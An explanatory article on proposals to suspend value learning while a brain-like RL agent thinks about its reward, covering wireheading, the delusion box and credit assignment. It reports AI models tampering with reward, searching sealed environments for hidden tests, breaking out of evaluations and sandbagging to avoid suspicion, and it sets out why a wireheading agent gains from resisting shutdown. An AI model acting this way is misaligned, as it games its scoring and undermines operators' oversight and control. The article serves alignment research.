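# Suspending reward learning while an agent thinks about its own reward system

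## How a brain-like agent learns what to want

Suspending reward learning is a proposed way to prevent a reward-learning artificial agent from coming to want the reward itself. Whenever the agent thinks about its own reward system, the process that shapes its desires would stop or slow down, so that a reward following the thought would not make the thought more attractive.

The proposal belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a running numerical score. Much of the proposal's vocabulary comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what he calls brain-like AGI, artificial general intelligence that would learn and think on the same principles as the human brain. Nobody has built such a system. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes describes the brain as running a form of reinforcement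 learning that engineers have not yet invented.

### One bite of cake

A woman orders a cake she has never tasted. She knows that it is soft, that it will probably be sweet, and that her fork will get it to her mouth. This knowledge is part of her world-model, the learned model of how things are and what follows from what. The model also covers the woman herself. The thought of eating the cake has a mild appeal, which comes from her value function, a learned estimate of how good a thought, plan or situation is.

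Then she takes the bite, and it is much better than she expected. Her innate circuits respond to the taste with a strong reward signal, the number that a built-in reward function outputs from moment to moment to drive learning. The reward prediction error is the difference between this reward and what her value function predicted. Here the error is large and positive, so her value function changes, and the thought of this cake will appeal to her more next time. A stale slice would have produced a negative error and made the thought less appealing.

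The reward function is built in and responds to the bite, while the value function is learned and responds to the thought of the bite. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes adds the restriction that the agent cannot run its reward function on hypothetical situations. The woman has to eat a cake to find out how her taste circuits will respond to it.

Byrnes calls this kind of system model-based reinforcement learning. The agent uses its world-model to work out where a plan would lead, and its value function to judge whether that would be good. So it pursues whatever the value function currently rates highly, which in this case is cake. It generally doesn't pursue a higher reward signal, even though the reward signal is what made the cake attractive.

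The standard rule for updating a value function is temporal-difference learning. In its basic form, it computes the reward prediction error $\delta$ as

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s$ is the situation at one moment, $s'$ the situation at the next, $r$ the reward that arrives in between, and $V$ the value function's estimate. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts whatever still lies ahead. In words: take the reward received, add the value now expected, and subtract the value expected a moment ago. The old estimate then moves by some fraction $\alpha$ of the error, the learning rate:

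$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Suppose raising the fork had a value of 2. The bite brings a reward of 6, and finishing the slice now has a value of 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $6 + 0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 8.5$. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of raising the fork goes from 2 to 3.7. If that value had already been 10.5, the same bite would have produced no error and no learning, because the agent would have predicted the outcome correctly.

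Value also spreads backwards, to moments when no reward arrives. Suppose that seeing the cake on the counter had a value of 1, and that on her next visit this leads straight to raising the fork. The reward for that step is zero, but the error is still $0.9 \times 3.7 - 1 = 2.33$, so the sight of the cake gains value from what it leads to. Through chains like this, an agent comes to want things several steps removed from any reward.

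The proposal would act on the learning rate. If $\alpha$ drops to zero at some moment, the reward still arrives and the error may be as large as ever, but $V(s)$ does not change.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that mostly doesn't. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. On his account, it learns from scratch, building up the world-model and proposing thoughts. He uses "thought" broadly, to include plans, memories and whatever a person is perceiving or attempting. The Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The genome wires it directly, and it supplies the reward. For example, pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. The reward also reflects various social drives.

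The Steering Subsystem, however, has no common sense. It can register low blood sugar, but it has no concept of a bakery. In Byrnes's model, learned predictors called Thought Assessors translate thoughts like "I'll stop at the bakery on the way home" into terms that its simple hardwired circuits can use. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, the fifth post in his series, places these predictors in the striatum and some neighbouring regions. Each learns to predict a particular signal, such as pain in the arm, goosebumps, the release of the stress hormone cortisol, or eating. One predicts what Byrnes calls valence, roughly the snap judgement that a thought is good or bad, and is essentially the value function.

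Roughly speaking, a decision begins when the cortex comes up with a thought and the Thought Assessors make predictions about it. The hardwired Steering Subsystem combines those predictions with what it senses directly, such as hunger or pain, and reaches an overall verdict. A thought with a good verdict persists and can guide action, while one with a bad verdict is replaced by another. The verdict can change with the state of the body. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes how the hypothalamus makes plans that look likely to end in a big meal more appealing when the person is hungry and less appealing when the person is too full.

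In Byrnes's example, he is downstairs and cold, and it occurs to him to put on a sweater that is upstairs. The pleasure of wearing it comes about thirty seconds later, when the brainstem can react to its warmth and touch. Until then the brainstem has no evidence either way, so it uses the striatum's positive estimate, which keeps him climbing the stairs. His surroundings change along the way, but the idea of putting on the sweater stays in his head. When the pleasure arrives, the learning algorithm can therefore connect it to the idea in a single step, without working back through every stair. For such an agent, the $s$ in the equation has to include what the agent is thinking as well as where it is.

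In the textbook learning rule, value estimates the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain does something closer to predicting the next verdict from the Steering Subsystem, whenever that comes. Leaving out the discount, the error is $g - V(s)$ when the Steering Subsystem delivers a verdict $g$ of its own. When it merely accepts the current estimate, the error is $V(s') - V(s)$, which is zero as long as nothing relevant changes. As evidence against a sum of rewards, he points out that forty seconds of pain from a stubbed toe does not seem twice as bad afterwards as twenty seconds. The two versions are equivalent for a program like AlphaGo, which receives one reward at the end of each game of Go, and Byrnes doubts that the choice matters much overall. It also matters little to the proposal, because both versions change values in response to an error and use a learning rate to set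 the size of the change.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this is true of real brains. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives what he admits is a caricature of the debate. He counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and many builders of computational brain models as sympathetic to the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as opponents, along with researchers such as Joshua Tenenbaum who model the mind as a set of probabilistic programs. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, calls Byrnes's picture a remarkable synthesis, but its author is not a neutral judge, because he proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals.

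The safety argument requires weaker assumptions than the neuroscience does. Even if Pinker is right that the human cortex comes with innate concepts, engineers could still build a machine with a reward function, a learned value function and a learned world-model. They have already built small ones, such as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns both a model of its game and a value function. Innate concepts would, however, weaken the argument that this design must be able to produce general intelligence because it already has in people.

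Today's chatbots fit this picture poorly. Byrnes holds that large language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and that one cannot infer from their behaviour how a brain-like agent would behave. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because developers also train these models with reinforcement learning. But the models still lack the separate component for storing desires that the proposal assumes.

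### Learning what is true and learning what to want

A brain-like agent updates its world-model and its desires at the same time, and the proposal would suspend only the updates to its desires. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, illustrates the difference. If someone tells Byrnes that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, his world-model changes but his desires stay the same. If he tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, he gains a new desire. Desires can also be lost, as when a depressed person stops enjoying an old pastime and no longer wants to do it.

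A brain-like agent learns beliefs from sensory evidence, and it learns desires from reward through temporal-difference updates or something similar. Beliefs and desires are easy to confuse because both affect behaviour. If the woman hears that the bakery has moved, she will walk to a different street tomorrow, but she will want the cake just as much. A desire can also stay in the brain for years without affecting behaviour. Byrnes, for example, wants to visit Paris but has never been.

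He rules out switching off the learning of beliefs, because an agent has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. Switching off the learning of desires in some situations but not others seems less crazy to him. The agent could still form beliefs about its own reward system, such as where in its code the reward is computed, what the reward depends on and how somebody might alter it. The hope is that it would learn these facts without developing desires about them.

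That hope depends on beliefs and desires being stored separately. Byrnes expects them to be two connected but distinct data structures, each too large and tangled for anyone to read directly. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects a single structure that contains both implicitly. If Wentworth is right, there may be no way to switch off the updating of desires without also switching off a good deal of ordinary learning. Byrnes grants that even the simpler distinction between behaviour and desire is fuzzy and contested in systems trained like today's language models. The proposal therefore depends on an assumption about how future machines will be designed.

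### Wireheading, reward tampering and specification gaming

The longer the desire-learning process runs, the more closely the value function matches the reward function. The process is meant to do this, but it causes trouble because the value function also comes to match the reward function's mistakes. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes this as a steady pressure that designers have to work against, and doubts that anyone can write a reward function without exploitable flaws. Three overlapping terms describe what an agent might do under that pressure.

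Specification gaming means earning reward in a way that the reward function allows but its designers did not intend. Suppose an agent earns reward when a program file contains no memory leaks, a common programming fault. It can earn that reward by deleting everything in the file, because an empty file has no leaks.

Reward tampering means changing the reward function, its inputs or its output. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when its camera shows a clean floor could tamper with the input by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens.

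Wireheading is the extreme case of tampering, in which the agent gets reward by acting directly on the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through electrodes in their brains. The software equivalent is an agent that finds the memory location holding its reward and writes the largest possible number there.

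Many cases fall under more than one heading. Byrnes imagines an agent that is rewarded when humans give it positive feedback, and that kidnaps their families to make sure they do. This is specification gaming, because the reward function depends only on positive feedback, not on how the agent gets it. It is also tampering, because the agent has corrupted an input. Byrnes also classifies wireheading as specification gaming. The label matters little, though one could object that an agent that overwrites its reward has bypassed the reward function rather than satisfied it.

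What the agent has to think about matters more. To overwrite its reward on purpose, an agent needs some representation of that reward in its world-model, which at least provides a possible trigger for a rule that suspends learning during thoughts about reward. The agent that empties the file may be thinking only about the file, in which case nothing would trigger the rule.

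## Why an agent might tamper with its reward, and why that is dangerous

An agent can know where its reward comes from without having a motive to tamper with that reward. Such a motive can arise in two ways, and suspending reward learning would affect only one of them.

On the planning route, the agent predicts future reward and carries out the plan with the highest predicted total. If a cleaning robot that plans this way has an accurate description of its own software, it can work out, without trying it first, that writing a large number into one memory location would produce more reward than years of sweeping. On the learning route, the agent chooses plans by its learned value function, and tampering appeals to it only because of past updates. For example, a photograph may have once fallen across the robot's camera just before a burst of reward, so the robot learned to value covering the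 camera. Or some of the credit for ordinary rewards may have gone to the concept of reward itself, so the robot now values any plan that leads to more reward.

An agent on the planning route picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m \mid a\right]$$

where the world-model supplies the predicted rewards. The learning rate $\alpha$ does not appear, so setting it to zero leaves the tampering plan looking as good as before. People show something of the difference between the two routes with cocaine. Reading about its effects rarely makes anyone an addict, while taking it can.

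Actual programs can judge plans by both predicted rewards and learned values. MuZero looks several moves ahead, adds up the rewards that its model predicts, and uses its value function to estimate the rewards after that. A learning gate, the rule that would suspend value updates, would not affect the reward predictions, because they are beliefs. So the proposal suits an agent that judges plans by learned desires alone.

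An agent that has learned to want reward for its own sake can use its world-model to plan for reward as skilfully as an agent built to maximise it. A gate on reward learning therefore has to work before that desire forms.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the planning route a formal treatment. Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience. Between the agent and the world they put a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. The world sends out an observation $o^e_t$, the agent chooses a program $d_t$ for the box, and what reaches the agent is

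$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes observations through unchanged. But a reinforcement-learning agent's observation includes its reward, here a number between 0 and 1, so the agent can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step.

It does not have to be sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least $p \times 1$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1-p) \times 1$. The first exceeds the second when

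$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds confident. If honest work earns 0.9, it will do so by the time it is about 91% confident. These thresholds are upper limits because they assume that, if there is no box, an agent that ignores the idea earns perfect reward and one that tries it earns nothing. Under milder assumptions, the agent would switch sooner.

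Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would also use the box, since they judge success by observations they can fake. An agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using it, because fake observations teach it nothing about the world outside. So the problem extends to any score that an agent computes from inputs it controls. However, this argument is based on the assumption that the agent maximises that score, and is no reason to think that training produces such agents.

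### Planning without a reason to tamper

If fake reward counts towards a planner's score, one option is to score the state of the world, as the agent's model represents it, instead of the reward that arrives. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach. It requires an accurate model of the world, but an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Defining the score is harder. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers would have to define a vague goal like making people happy in terms of internal representations that they may be unable to read.

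Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of reward without the incentive to fake it. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about a true utility function $u^*$ that it does not know. Someone, say a chess judge, observes the state $s$ and issues an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives only

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ describes whatever has happened to the signal on the way. With honest sensors, $d_s$ leaves the number alone. With a rigged sensor it might return 1 whatever the judge decides.

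Treating reward as evidence does not prevent tampering, because an agent can manufacture evidence. Suppose the chess agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing has utility −1 and one-third likely that it has utility +1. A neutral position is worth 0 on either hypothesis. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1, the report fits only the second hypothesis. The agent would then conclude that losing has utility +1, so it scores this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

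The remedy compares two predictions. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, and it takes any rigging into account. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$, given the agent's current beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might produce. In the rigged loss, the agent is certain of observing 1, but it gives only a one-third chance to the hypothesis on which losing deserves 1. The two predictions disagree, so the constraint forbids the action. For the actions that remain, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value reduces to

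$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

Here $B(s \mid a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the agent's current confidence in utility function $u$. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. Losing is now worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(+1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from rewards as they arrive, and no one has to list the actions that count as wireheading.

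A toy experiment used 20 states and rewards from −3 to 3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always went to a state where a delusion gave it a reward of 3. Under most settings, the constraint let the other agent choose only states with accurate sensors.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensors are honest, and that at least one permitted action exists. Designers must also supply a suitable set of candidate utility functions with starting probabilities. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the result holds when the predictions match only approximately, which is the case that matters for any real system.

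Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simpler idea, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. The agent scores imagined futures with its current reward function. $\Theta_t$ denotes the settings of the reward function at time $t$. A standard agent at time $k$ maximises the sum of future rewards $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, each computed with the settings in force at time $t$. An agent using current-reward-function optimisation instead maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. If the cleaning robot imagines rewriting its reward function to give the maximum reward for ever, it scores that future with its current function, which gives no reward because the floor is still dirty.

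But designers sometimes need to correct a reward function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user fixes the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward function's settings directly. A standard agent uses these tiles to make the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

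An agent's behavior under its current reward function depends on whether it plans for later changes to that function. If it foresees that a corrected function would redirect its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though the current function will govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the correction goes through and it gathers diamonds. But this second agent also has no reason to protect its reward function. *The Veto Variable (2026)*, a paper on human override, cites earlier work by Everitt and others in which an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification may alter itself out of indifference.

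Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world without regard to later reward functions. The first assumption can fail in ordinary situations, such as when other parties can inspect the reward function. An agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The result for the agent that foresees its change of mind also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will behave.

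Using the current reward function also doesn't help if the agent corrupts the function's inputs. If a cleaning robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, the current function will be as wrong as any later one. Everitt and colleagues consider computing reward from the agent's beliefs instead, since the robot still believes the floor is dirty after taping up the photograph. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. None of these designs fixes a badly chosen reward function.

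A brain-like agent judges imagined situations by its present desires, much as an agent using current-reward-function optimisation judges them by today's reward function. If the brain-like agent has no desire for reward, learning that tampering would produce a lot of it doesn't motivate the agent to tamper. But its value function keeps changing, and one unexpectedly large reward after an act of tampering could lead it to value tampering. Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent that change, so suspending reward learning would have to.

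### Why a wireheading agent would not be harmless

A wireheading agent can be a threat to people as well as useless to its owners, because of what it does before it tampers with its reward. If it wants reward over a long period and understands its situation, it will expect people to notice that it has stopped working and to switch it off or repair it, which would end the reward. It therefore has a reason to prevent them from doing so in advance.

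Some invented numbers show how this changes the plan. Suppose an agent cares about the next 1,000 steps. Honest work earns 0.5 per step, for a total of 500. Tampering earns 1 per step, but after ten steps the operators switch the agent off, so it collects 10. Honest work wins easily. If the agent can first make sure that nobody switches it off, however, tampering earns nearly 1,000. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it with 10. It beats honest work when

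$$1000q + 10(1-q) > 500,$$

or when $q$ is above about 0.495. So the threat of shutdown restrains an agent that expects to lose a struggle with its operators, and gives a more capable agent a reason to start one. Promising repair in place of shutdown makes matters slightly worse. The agent would then collect 10 from tampering and 495 from honest work afterwards, which is more than 500, and preventing the repair would still be worth almost twice as much.

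Ring and Orseau reached a related conclusion by letting the environment overwrite the agent's code. In the case they considered, the agent either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output zero. An intact agent with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward at every step. It then only needs to stay intact, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. They showed this in a deliberately simple case, for an agent that already knows its environment, and argued more informally that it holds in general under reasonable circumstances.

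Ring and Orseau reject the comparison between reward tampering and drug use for their reinforcement-learning agent. An intense high disables a person's thinking, but the agent only has to falsify the part of its input that carries the reward. It still receives everything else and reasons as well as before. The rats in the original wireheading experiments, by contrast, forgot to eat and sleep, which endangered their survival.

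The objection is stronger for a brain-like agent, which might really end up in a stupor. If the Steering Subsystem gives every thought the maximum reward, nothing favours a useful thought over a useless one. With a constant reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the updating rule also moves the value of every situation towards $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, which removes the differences that used to guide the agent.

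But the agent would fall into a stupor only after the reward began. Unlike the rats, an agent that can foresee shutdown can also foresee this incapacity and prepare for it while it can still think clearly. For instance, it might seize control of its power supply or build a second system to protect it.

The argument depends on what the agent wants. A robot that has only learned to like covering its camera is a nuisance, and it has little reason to care about the long term. An agent is dangerous if it wants reward over the long term, this desire outweighs everything else it cares about, and it can resist its operators.

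### What trained systems have done

In experiments, small agents trained by reinforcement learning readily learned to tamper with their reward when they had an action for it. *Satisfied, Not Solving (2026)* studies agents whose rewards have a built-in limit, modelled on bodily needs that can be satisfied, which might be expected to make them less inclined to cheat. On DoorKey, a grid task that involves unlocking a door, these agents solved 71 of 80 runs without a tampering action and 2 of 80 with one. On a second task, they solved 20 of 20 runs without the action and none of 20 with it, though the researchers had expected 6 successes with it. The tampering action was built in, so the results don't show whether an agent would devise one.

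Language models offer a harder test because they can read and edit the code that scores them. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues reported that language models trained on simple forms of specification gaming sometimes went on to tamper with their reward directly. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They say such tampering persists at low rates despite standard countermeasures, but had not been confirmed to emerge under natural conditions. They rate the evidence for reward hacking, which includes both gaming and tampering, as "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability.

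Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, isolated the learning route in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model did a task under three conditions. In the first, it graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In the second, it still graded its answer, but its reward was based on the correct answer. In the third, the control, it received the same external reward and gave no grades. On one-sentence summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward soon earned close to the maximum, but its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control.

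Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. More than half of the gap therefore looks like ordinary overconfidence, and the link between grade and reward added the remaining 0.37 or so. Training could have produced this increase without either model understanding that its grade was its reward, because the updates made whatever earned reward more likely. A gate that suspends learning only when a model thinks about its reward might therefore never have closed.

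A gap between reward and performance does not by itself show that an agent meant to cheat. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into grid worlds designed to test reinforcement-learning agents. In one, Tomato Watering, an agent can exploit the observations its reward depends on. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26, against 3.41 on a hidden measure of what the designers intended, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts described neither the task nor the reward, so a model could hardly have set out to cheat. To test whether the missing description mattered, Çağatan and Zhao stated the goal in a different world, a boat race. One model's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well short of the maximum of about 45. They also found that further reinforcement learning widened the gap between observed and hidden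 reward, but they did not run that training on the tomato world.

Coding models have gone to more trouble, mostly to find answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard software problems in an environment sealed against leaks. Nearly every model tried to recover the solution anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, some inspected the stored files underneath that history, and others searched the whole file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. This is specification gaming, since the models left the scoring alone and looked for something that would pass. Gui attributes it to a shortcut models learned in earlier training environments where the answer did leak.

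Other evidence suggests that agents are interested in the scoring itself. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which broke out of an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand its scorer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

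Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a way to measure a model's interest in its grader without relying on what the model writes about its reasons. They trained two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A model with no interest in the grader should not break the promise more often just because the grader would approve.

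They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities and before any safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Separately, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

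None of these models had to tamper with anything to please the grader, so the experiment measures a motive for tampering, not the act. Models also sometimes recognise such setups as tests, as Højmark and colleagues found in transcripts, and change their answers accordingly. Still, the o3 result involves both routes. Changing the late snapshot's belief about the grader changed its behaviour, as it would for a planner, but its sensitivity to that belief had grown during training. A learning gate would have had to intervene while that sensitivity was growing, and the model had no separate store of desires for the gate to protect.

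## How thinking about reward can turn into wanting it

An agent can want reward for its own sake only if it has a concept of reward. Byrnes holds that people can like or dislike only things that exist in their world-model. A woman might love a kind of music the first time she hears it, but she could not have wanted it or planned to hear it beforehand, because she had no concept of it. An AI might think of its reward as a number in memory, while a person might have only a vague idea of feeling good, but either counts as a concept of reward.

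An agent can have such a concept and be indifferent to it. The concept becomes attractive through credit assignment, the process that determines which concepts gain or lose value when a prediction error occurs. Byrnes suspects that the brain uses the obvious rule, at least to a first approximation: "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." If the woman with the cake is thinking about the cake when she tastes the surprisingly good bite, the thought of cake gains value. If she is also thinking that she is about to feel wonderful, that thought gains value too, even though it didn't make the cake taste better.

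The rule is mechanical and often wrong. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love. Later that evening she realized she was coming down with the flu. Similarly, someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may end up fonder of hard work, or of the underwear she was wearing.

### An example with two concepts

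Suppose an agent's value function has only two terms, one for its task and one for its reward concept:

$$V = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 while the agent is thinking about the task and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ does the same for thoughts about reward. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how attractive the two concepts are. To keep the example short, each episode ends when the reward $r$ arrives, so the prediction error is $\delta = r - V$. A weight changes only if its concept is active:

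$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i$$

Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. Suppose the agent always has both concepts in mind while it works, and the task earns a reward of 1. The first error is 1, so both weights rise to 0.2. The second time, the value function predicts 0.4, so the error is 0.6 and both weights rise to 0.32. They level off at 0.5 each, where the value function correctly predicts a reward of 1. The agent now finds the idea of reward as attractive as the task, although thinking about reward made no difference to what it earned.

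The agent may also do the task many times without thinking about reward, and still earn 1. On those occasions the value function predicts only 0.5, so the task's weight rises. When both concepts are next active, the prediction is above 1, so the error is negative and both weights fall slightly. Over many episodes of both kinds, $w_1$ goes to 1 and $w_2$ returns to 0. A learning gate would also stop this downward correction, because it happens while the agent is thinking about reward.

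Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that when an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thoughts about reward could gain strength from all of them, while thoughts about mazes gain strength only from mazes. If we extend the example to nine equally common tasks, with the reward concept active in all of them, each task ends up with a weight of about 0.1 and the reward concept with about 0.9. Turner adds that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarding activities.

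A faulty reward function gives the reward concept even more weight. Suppose the function gives a reward of 1 for some completed tasks and 0 for others. The agent can tell in advance which ones will be rewarded, and it thinks about reward only during those. Completing a task without thinking about reward then earns 0, and completing one while thinking about reward earns 1. So $w_1$ goes to 0 and $w_2$ goes to 1, which correctly reflects that completing a task is not enough to earn reward.

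Finally, suppose the agent that had settled on $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ accidentally discovers how to tamper with its reward. It receives a reward of 10 while thinking about reward and not about the task. The error is 10, so $w_2$ jumps from 0 to 2. After a single experience, reward is twice as attractive as the task. With repetition, $w_2$ approaches 10.

A real value function would have far more terms, and it could learn about combinations of concepts. For instance, it might value the reward concept only in connection with tampering. But the example still shows that the credit the reward concept gets depends on how often it is active and whether it predicts anything that the agent's other concepts do not.

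### What keeps credit away from the reward concept

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes gives several reasons why a desire for reward might stay small or never form. One is that if credit goes mainly to whatever was active just before the prediction error, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much of it. Something earlier, such as the sight of a cake, is more likely to get the credit.

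How much protection this gives depends on when credit is assigned and when the thought of reward occurs. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when someone punches him in the back. If his brain assigned credit instantly, he would afterwards expect back pain whenever he thought of the programme. He believes that attention turns to the pain and its likely cause before credit is assigned. After a pleasant surprise, the same short delay might leave time for the thought "that felt wonderful" to arise and receive credit. Timing also gives no protection when the agent anticipates its reward, because the thought of reward then comes first. Some credit also reaches further back through an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent activity.

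Another reason is that a brain may be set up to give credit to some kinds of concept and not others. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting. They do not easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds, so it can only learn to respond to tastes. Such a built-in bias is called a prior. In the two-concept example, if the reward concept learns at a tenth of the task concept's rate and both are always active, they end up at about 0.91 for the task and 0.09 for reward, instead of 0.5 each.

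Byrnes thinks there may be a bias towards simple sensory patterns and against abstract ideas, though he admits he is confused about how it works. Such a bias would make a person less likely to start wanting the reward signal, which to them is an abstract idea from neuroscience. It might not protect an AI that can see its current reward on a screen, because the display is a simple sensory pattern.

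The last of these reasons is what Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns early that eating candy feels good. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the same pleasure. This doesn't make her want the signals, because the thought of candy already predicts the reward, leaving no prediction error to assign to them. In the example, if $w_1$ has reached 1 before the agent thinks about reward, the prediction is already correct, and $w_2$ stays at 0 however often the two concepts occur together.

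Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned to expect a shock after a light will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the shock. The protection lasts only while the older prediction is accurate. Byrnes acknowledges that a better predictor can still displace an established one. Tampering and a faulty reward function both produce rewards that thoughts about the task do not predict.

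Together these effects suggest that an agent will usually come to want something conspicuous that happens shortly before its reward. Byrnes imagines an agent that receives reward whenever a big red button on the wall goes down. It would probably want the button pressed, and might seize control of it. But it wouldn't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it fully understood the wiring.

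A reader told Byrnes that this balance looks delicate. The reader argued that a very dim agent would be happy with a video of the button being pressed, a smarter one would care about the real button, and a slightly smarter one still would follow the wire back to its own reward circuit. Byrnes answered that no reward follows the video, so an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in it, much as a depressed person may stop playing jazz after finding that it no longer gives her pleasure. He also said that understanding the wire does not change the agent's desires. The agent might even object to short-circuiting it, since that would break the button and leave the agent no longer caring about buttons. Byrnes agreed, however, that an agent that short-circuited the wire once would want to do it again.

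### Knowing about a reward and having had it

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident it would give him very intense feelings, but he finds the thought of taking it mostly neutral. On his account, only his world-model has learned about those feelings, and that knowledge does not automatically transfer to his value function.

In the two-concept example, an agent might know that tampering would earn it a reward of 10 while $w_2$ is still 0. It would then rate a plan to tamper at 0 until it first received that reward. Turner concludes that agents that might press their own reward button by accident while exploring should be kept away from it until they can understand what pressing it would do to them.

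Whether knowledge stays separate from desire depends on the agent's design, though. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* also describes an agent that can run through an imagined plan, notice a mismatch between its value function and the rewards its model predicts, and change one to match the other. If engineers let an agent do this freely, an imagined reward of 10 could raise $w_2$ much as a real one would, and reading about tampering might be enough to make the agent want to tamper. People apparently don't come to want cocaine this way. An engineer who wanted the same protection for an agent would have to build it in, or gate updates from imagined rewards as well as real ones.

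### Weak and strong wireheading drives

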